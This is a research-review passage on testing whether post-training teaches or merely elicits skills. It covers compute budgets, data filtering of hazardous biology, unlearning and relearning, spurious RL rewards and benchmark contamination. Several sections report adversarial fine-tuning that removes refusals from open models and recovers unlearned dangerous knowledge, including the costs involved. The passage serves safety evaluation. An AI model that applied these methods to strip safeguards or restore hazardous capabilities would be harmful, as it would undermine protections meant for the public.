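Whether a compute budget should include the teacher model's training depends on the question. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to help build a data filter, and they counted the compute used to run it but not to train it. Leaving out the training compute is reasonable for a developer's budget, because anyone can download Llama, but it would be wrong in a test of what a student model already knew. Human-written data raise the same problem, because the experts' knowledge adds nothing to the operation count. A compute budget therefore also needs a rule for what outside knowledge the procedure may use.

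### From default behaviour to complete retraining

If C is close to zero, it allows little more than one answer to a plain question. Only the model's default behaviour counts as a skill in that case, and almost any improvement from fine-tuning refutes the ceiling claim.

If C is unlimited, fine-tuning can overwrite the weights completely, so even a network with random weights "has" every skill that any training could produce. A finite C also makes the claim trivially true if it is at least as large as the post-training budget, because any skill that post-training produces with C operations or fewer counts, by definition, as one the base model already had.

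One proposed cut-off is a fixed share of pretraining compute, such as 1%. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2022, based on the small share of compute it used to fine-tune GPT-3. But 1% can allow a lot of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models on 550 billion tokens, so 1% would cover fine-tuning on 5.5 billion tokens, roughly the length of 50,000 novels. The cut-off also rises if the developer pretrains for longer on text unrelated to the skill.

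### A budget for an attacker

A compute budget can also be chosen to answer a practical question. To estimate the risks of releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of GPU time who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

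OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning did not bring the model to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI expects a model to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. In cybersecurity, its gain on professional-level hacking challenges was within the margin of error, and it failed every exercise in a simulated network unless it received hints. It scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests.

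Wallace and colleagues also considered spending the compute on sampling, and estimated by extrapolation that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Supervised training on successful solutions by a precursor of o3 did not help, so training on a stronger model's solutions doesn't always improve a weaker one.

The study estimates what a given budget can achieve. The true limit may be higher, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and that more pretraining on the biology texts left out earlier might have improved performance further. They also did not need to establish whether fine-tuning elicited existing biology skills or taught new ones, because an attacker could use the improvements either way. A claim about a pretraining ceiling does depend on that distinction, which cannot be determined from the budget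 alone.

### Comparing with a model that lacks the skill

The distinction becomes measurable with a second model, M₀, which is known to lack the skill. Let C(M) be the compute that a given procedure needs to bring the base model M to a target score, and C(M₀) the compute it needs to bring M₀ to the same score. The saving is

C(M₀) − C(M).

If M needs 10¹⁷ operations and M₀ needs 10¹⁹, something in M saved 99% of the work. If both need 10¹⁷, the skill takes little compute to teach, and M's quick success is no evidence that pretraining supplied it. Both models train on the same data, so the work a teacher or human experts put into it doesn't affect the comparison.

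M₀ should resemble M in every other respect. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a network with random weights as a baseline for their measurements in bits. Such a network is a poor choice here because it also lacks language, so a large saving might show only that M can read.

O'Brien and colleagues produced much better comparison models by filtering the pretraining data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, including one on all the data. For others, they removed documents about biology that could be misused and replaced them so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Their strong filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a final stage with more scientific text. A weaker filter used a trained classifier to keep some of the final-stage documents that the strong filter removed.

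They tested the models on questions from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of biological knowledge that serves as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In one test, the model saw four possible answers. In the other, it rated each answer separately, which makes it harder to guess by comparing them. Random guessing scores 25% on both:

| Pretraining data | Choosing among four answers | Rating answers separately | Average on four general tests |
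|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filters barely affected general ability. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models were merely less used to multiple-choice questions. After practice with questions on other subjects, the unfiltered model and the one with the weaker filter both improved by about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed almost the same.

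Then they fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing topics for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by existing post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains an unfiltered model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. That model's pretraining data included the biology, so fine-tuning could recover knowledge that the filtered models had to learn.

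In a second experiment, which separates recovery from learning more clearly, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the filtered topics. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Unrelated text can hardly have taught the circuit-broken models this biology, so they must still have had it.

By the formula above, training on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, as much as drawing 1,024 long samples for each of about 220 problems. That is about 0.06% of the compute used for pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues say it is not a very large amount in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs.

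The filtered models answered questions well when the relevant passage was in the prompt, so they lacked facts more than the ability to use them. This limits how much filtering can help with the dispute over reasoning, because a list of technical terms can identify most documents about a branch of biology but not every example of logical deduction on the web. To study reasoning, researchers may have to build the pretraining data themselves, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did with their invented grammar.

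### How much fine-tuning do filtered models need?

Two studies from 2026 measure how much compute it takes to catch up with an unfiltered model. Both use medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In both, the target is the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers from PubMed, which measures how well it predicts their text.

Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, removing either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens from the training data. Before any fine-tuning, their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

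They also applied an unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. The unlearned model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered ones, so a test before fine-tuning would have ranked it lowest in medical knowledge. Yet in fine-tuning it caught up with the unfiltered model using one-thirteenth of the tokens that the token-filtered model needed. This is strong evidence that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

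Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression during pretraining. They removed medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made some of the removed text less likely. For models with about a billion parameters, the table shows how much fine-tuning on PubMed brought each one level with the unfiltered model. The last column converts this into samples of 4,000 tokens from the same model:

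| Treatment | Fine-tuning tokens | Samples of equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 75 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | about 110 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | about 170 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | about 1,570 |

The largest of these budgets is only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, so with a cut-off at 1% of pretraining compute, every one of these models would count as having the medical knowledge that its developers had tried to keep out. The target is also rather easy to reach. A text of 100,000 tokens is about as long as one novel and cannot contain most of medicine. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers, so testing the models on medical questions would be more convincing than measuring loss alone.

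Suppression also shows a weakness in measuring ignorance by how much fine-tuning a model needs. The suppressed model needed 20 times as many tokens as the one with filtering alone. It may have known less, since filtering leaves some medical text in the data. Suppression may also have arranged the weights so that medicine is harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave open which explanation is correct. A comparison model whose weights are harder to train would exaggerate the saving and make an ordinary base model appear to know more than it does.

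### Relearning what a model has unlearned

Unlearning experiments offer another comparison, because researchers know what the model could do before unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the data. In relearning experiments, researchers then fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how much of its lost performance returns. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), one model's score on the forgotten material fell from 78.9 to zero after unlearning and returned to 78.2 after relearning.

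If the fine-tuning data contain the forgotten facts, a full recovery is weak evidence that the model had retained them, since any model might learn them from the data. The speed of recovery is more informative. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models treated with several common unlearning methods rapidly recovered the forgotten knowledge, while a model retrained without the data to be forgotten was more resistant. Recovering facts that are missing from the fine-tuning data is stronger evidence. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on biology also restored forgotten knowledge of cybersecurity, which the biology texts are unlikely to have taught.

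*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects, like Harding and Sharadin, that fine-tuning produces a new model, so it recovers knowledge by emphasising key words in the prompt instead. The objection is fair when there is only one model. But if a retrained model needs far more fine-tuning than another model to reach the same score, the difference must come from their weights before fine-tuning.

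If unlearning damages a model's general abilities, relearning can repair that damage and make it look as if the model had retained hidden knowledge of the forgotten subject. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a version of Zephyr-7B that unlearning had damaged so badly that it scored only 26% on general questions. Relearning raised its score on the forgotten subject by 17 points, but it also raised its general score to 55%, so much of the apparent recovery came from repairing the general damage. Evaluators can detect this by testing unrelated subjects before and after relearning.

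A failure to relearn can also mislead an evaluator into concluding that the knowledge is gone. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tried five optimizer settings, which determine how training turns errors into changes to the weights, and three of them did not work as a test. With one optimizer, none of the unlearned models recovered any knowledge, although other settings brought much of it back.

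## How can a ceiling claim be tested so that it could fail?

An evaluator can get almost any verdict on a ceiling by choosing the checkpoint, prompt, checker or number of samples after seeing the results. Clinical researchers prevent this in drug trials by publishing the plan before they collect any data. A plan for testing a ceiling on RLVR could look like this:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The released 7B base model of Olmo 3 |
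| Post-training and budget | GRPO for 500 steps on 2,000 named problems, with eight samples per problem |
| Unit of skill | A single programming problem, from 500 that the training does not use |
| Success criterion | The program passes a set of hidden unit tests |
| Help allowed | For each model, the best of 50 prompts, chosen on separate problems; no tools |
| Sampling budget | The base model has the skill if 1,024 samples give it at least an even chance of one success |
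| Refutation | The trained model solves at least one problem in half of its samples or more, and the base model lacks that problem with 95% confidence |

An even chance of success within 1,024 samples corresponds to a success probability of 0.068% per sample. The AIME can't be used with this cutoff, because a program that only guessed would be right 0.1% of the time and so would count as having every skill in the test.

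The plan also has to specify the training problems. For the reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, the Qwen team at Alibaba kept only problems that its earlier models had solved in two to five of eight samples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* that the model lacked the "fundamental capability to learn from" problems solved less often. Training only on the filtered problems can make existing skills more reliable, but it is unlikely to disprove a ceiling claim.

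### Changing the number of samples afterwards

Suppose the plan allows 128 samples, and the base model fails a problem on all 128 while the trained model solves it 90% of the time. A defender of the ceiling then draws more samples from the base model. If the base model's chance of success is 1 in 10,000 per sample, it will very probably produce a correct answer within 30,000 samples.

That late success is a real finding about the base model, but the prediction about 128 samples still failed. If the claim's defender can keep sampling until a correct answer appears, no result can refute the claim. The defender can instead propose a new ceiling at 30,000 samples, test it on new problems and accept the result.

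A critic can make the opposite mistake by drawing too few samples. A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails eight samples in a row 66% of the time. If further training made the model solve 100 such problems reliably, about 66 would look like new skills, even though the base model would have solved nearly all of those with another 60 samples per problem.

### Where does pretraining end?

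Naming the checkpoint is difficult because developers now mix post-training material into the later part of pretraining. For Qwen2.5-Math, Yang and colleagues used an earlier model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, to write mathematical questions and answers. They combined these with web pages, books and code in a pretraining corpus of more than a trillion tokens. The earlier model had been trained with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so the "base" model learned partly by distillation from it. If the earlier model learned anything new from reinforcement learning, a test that starts from Qwen2.5-Math would count it as a result of pretraining.

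Other developers do something similar. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 36-trillion-token pretraining corpus that includes reasoning tasks and synthetic text. Nvidia has released a dataset in the style of supervised fine-tuning that is meant to be mixed into pretraining data (*dQwen3.5*, 2026).

The Allen Institute for AI discloses much more about Olmo 3. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of midtraining and 50 or 100 billion of training on longer texts. They put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. To measure the effect, they trained with and without this material on the same total number of tokens. Including it raised the average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 before any post-training.

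Because the institute publishes the data and checkpoints from every stage, an evaluator can start from a checkpoint before or after midtraining. The choice of checkpoint can greatly affect the result. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applied the same 500 steps of reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints of the older OLMo 2, using newly generated grade-school arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points. At the end of pretraining, it raised accuracy by 79.5 points from a starting level of 2.5%. Starting accuracy predicted these gains poorly, since two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

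A test on a released base model measures the combined limit of pretraining and midtraining. To find out what ordinary web text supplies, the evaluator has to start from a checkpoint from before midtraining.

### Scores that rise under random rewards

If a model improves although its training signal contains no information about the task, the improvement seems to prove that the skill was already there. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, produced the best-known case. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark started at 49.4%:

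| Reward | Responses that earn it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the most common of 64 earlier answers | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Any response, with a 50% chance | +21.4 |
| Format | Any response that puts an answer in a box | +13.8 |

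Random and wrong-answer rewards almost never helped Llama or OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues trace much of Qwen's gain to its habit of writing Python code in its solutions, even though it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, and it solved 61% of problems when it used code and 28% when it did not. After training with random rewards, about 96% of its solutions contained code.

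Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping, which limits how far GRPO can raise a token's probability in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% probability can rise to 60%, while a token at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally on average, but clipping restrains the less likely tokens more, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to write. Without clipping, some runs improved and others got worse.

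Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this bias is too small to be a useful learning signal, and report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* finds that this cannot be the whole explanation. When two OLMo 2 checkpoints were trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, describes the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

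### Memorised benchmarks

Qwen may also have seen the test problems in pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, neither model reproduced the missing text of any problem.

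They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. They conclude that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. The experiment is weaker evidence against other kinds of elicitation, because the model may not have had a better way of doing long calculations for random updates to bring out.

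Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the model. They copied activations from a version trained on spurious rewards into the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured how many newly correct answers this recovered. The results suggested that retrieval begins in layers 18 to 20, and they found no comparable pattern in Llama. They classified a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they set out to show. On LiveMathBench, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest this smaller gain came from better formatting or latent skills.

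Contamination biases a ceiling test toward finding a ceiling. If the base model has memorised an answer, it is more likely to solve the problem, which leaves fewer problems on which a trained model could exceed it. Given the first 60% of each problem, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed 4 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 word for word and none in AIME 2025. Yue and colleagues found that this same model could already solve every AIME 2024 problem that its RLVR-trained version solved.

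A leak doesn't always raise scores, though. Ettinger and colleagues found all of GSM8K in their midtraining data, and the model did better on GSM8K after they removed the leaked copies, probably because those copies were formatted differently from the test.

### What a gain from random rewards can prove

*Probe with Participation Trophies* proves that random rewards carry no information about correctness. Replacing the answer key would leave the probability distributions of the rewards, the updates and the final model unchanged. An average gain must therefore come from the starting weights and the training prompts.

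This is good evidence that training elicited something, but it may have been a memorised answer, a better format or a habit such as writing code. The gain counts as evidence of latent reasoning skill only if it appears on problems the model cannot have memorised and is measured against a base model with a good prompt. The other rewards in the table above are weaker tools for this purpose. A format reward teaches the format directly, and a wrong-answer reward also carries some information, because wrong answers are often close to the right ones and the model has to state a recognisable answer to earn the reward.

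The OLMo 2 experiments meet the condition about memorisation. At a checkpoint from shortly after midtraining began, random rewards raised accuracy on new arithmetic problems by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%. The results varied widely, with four of the eight runs ending between 59% and 77.5%. Across all twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. An evaluator who reports only the best run has used the answer key to choose it. Choosing among eight runs adds at most three bits of information, far too little to specify the rules of arithmetic, but it can make a rare lucky run look typical.

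In another experiment, the researchers replaced every training question with random tokens and kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Nonsense questions cannot teach arithmetic, so the model must have become better at using what it knew. The researchers concede that the model may only have learned to write its answers more reliably, and a thorough search for prompts would show how much of the gain the base model could reach without this training.

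The absence of a gain from random rewards proves much less than a gain would. At the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 gained 4.3 points from random rewards and 79.5 from correct ones. Correct rewards may have taught the model something new, but they may also have reinforced correct answers that it already produced occasionally and that random rewards did not single out.

### Controls

Before trusting a negative result, an evaluator should check that the test can detect teaching. One way is to distil a much stronger model into the same base model and repeat the test. If the distilled model also appears to solve nothing new, the problems are probably too easy or the sampling budget too generous, so a similar result for RLVR is weak evidence of a ceiling. Distillation can elicit existing skills as well as teach new ones, so fine-tuning the base model on a made-up rule is a clearer example of teaching.

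Running the same procedure on a randomly initialised network provides the opposite check by showing how much of a score comes from the procedure alone. This works for supervised fine-tuning and probes but is almost useless for RLVR, because a random network never produces a correct answer to reward. Models pretrained on filtered data are a closer comparison.

Invented tasks, such as the algebraic systems in Algebrarium, rule out memorised answers but not the use of familiar methods. For example, the random arithmetic expressions in *Reasoning or Memorization?* were new to Qwen, though it had seen addition and division before. The plan should therefore state which part of the task is supposed to be new.

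Giving both models the same prompt favors the trained model if it has spent hundreds of training steps adapting to that prompt. Without further training, Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 64.4% by making every response begin with a sentence that announced a solution in Python. In their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt unrelated to mathematics gained 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues likewise found that removing the chat template, the standard text that frames a user's message, brought the base model's scores close to those of its trained versions.

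Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official scores. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with solved examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning. A stricter rule is to try the same number of prompts on the base model and the trained model, then choose the best prompt for each on separate problems before the test.

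### From zero successes to a refutation

Suppose that, after these precautions, the base model fails all 1,024 samples on one problem and the trained model solves it 90% of the time. This looks like a rise from zero. By the rule of three, however, the base model's success probability could be as high as 0.29%, so the data show a rise by a factor of at least

0.90 / 0.0029 ≈ 300.

Such a large rise still does not refute the ceiling in the plan. At the plan's cutoff of 0.068%, the base model has an even chance of failing all 1,024 samples. To show with 95% confidence that its success probability is lower, the evaluator needs n failures in a row, where

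(1 − 0.00068)ⁿ = 0.05.

This gives an n of about 4,400. In general, refuting a ceiling at k samples takes about 4.3 times k consecutive failures, where 4.3 is ln 20 / ln 2 rounded.

Testing many problems requires a further correction, because the base model may fail every sample on some of them by chance. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate of 5% by the number of problems. With 500 problems, that leaves 0.01% for each. Zero successes in 1,024 samples then establish only that the base model's success probability is below 0.9%, and the guaranteed rise shrinks from 300-fold to 100-fold. The correction affects only the estimate of how weak the base model was. Training clearly had an effect, because luck cannot explain a rise from 0.9% to 90%.

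Meeting the plan's cutoff for all 500 problems would take about 13,600 samples each, or 6.8 million in total. Sampling in two stages takes far fewer samples. The evaluator first draws 1,024 samples per problem and keeps the problems that the base model never solved and the trained model solves at least half the time. If 20 remain, the evaluator discards the first samples and draws new ones from both models for these problems only. The permitted error rate becomes 5% divided by 20, so each problem needs about 8,900 consecutive failures from the base model. Both stages together take about 690,000 samples from the base model.

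The ceiling claim in the plan is false if, on even one of the 20 problems, the base model gets every new sample wrong and the trained model again succeeds at least half the time. If the base model later solves that problem with a new prompt or after a million samples, that would support a different ceiling claim, one that allows the base model other prompts or more samples.
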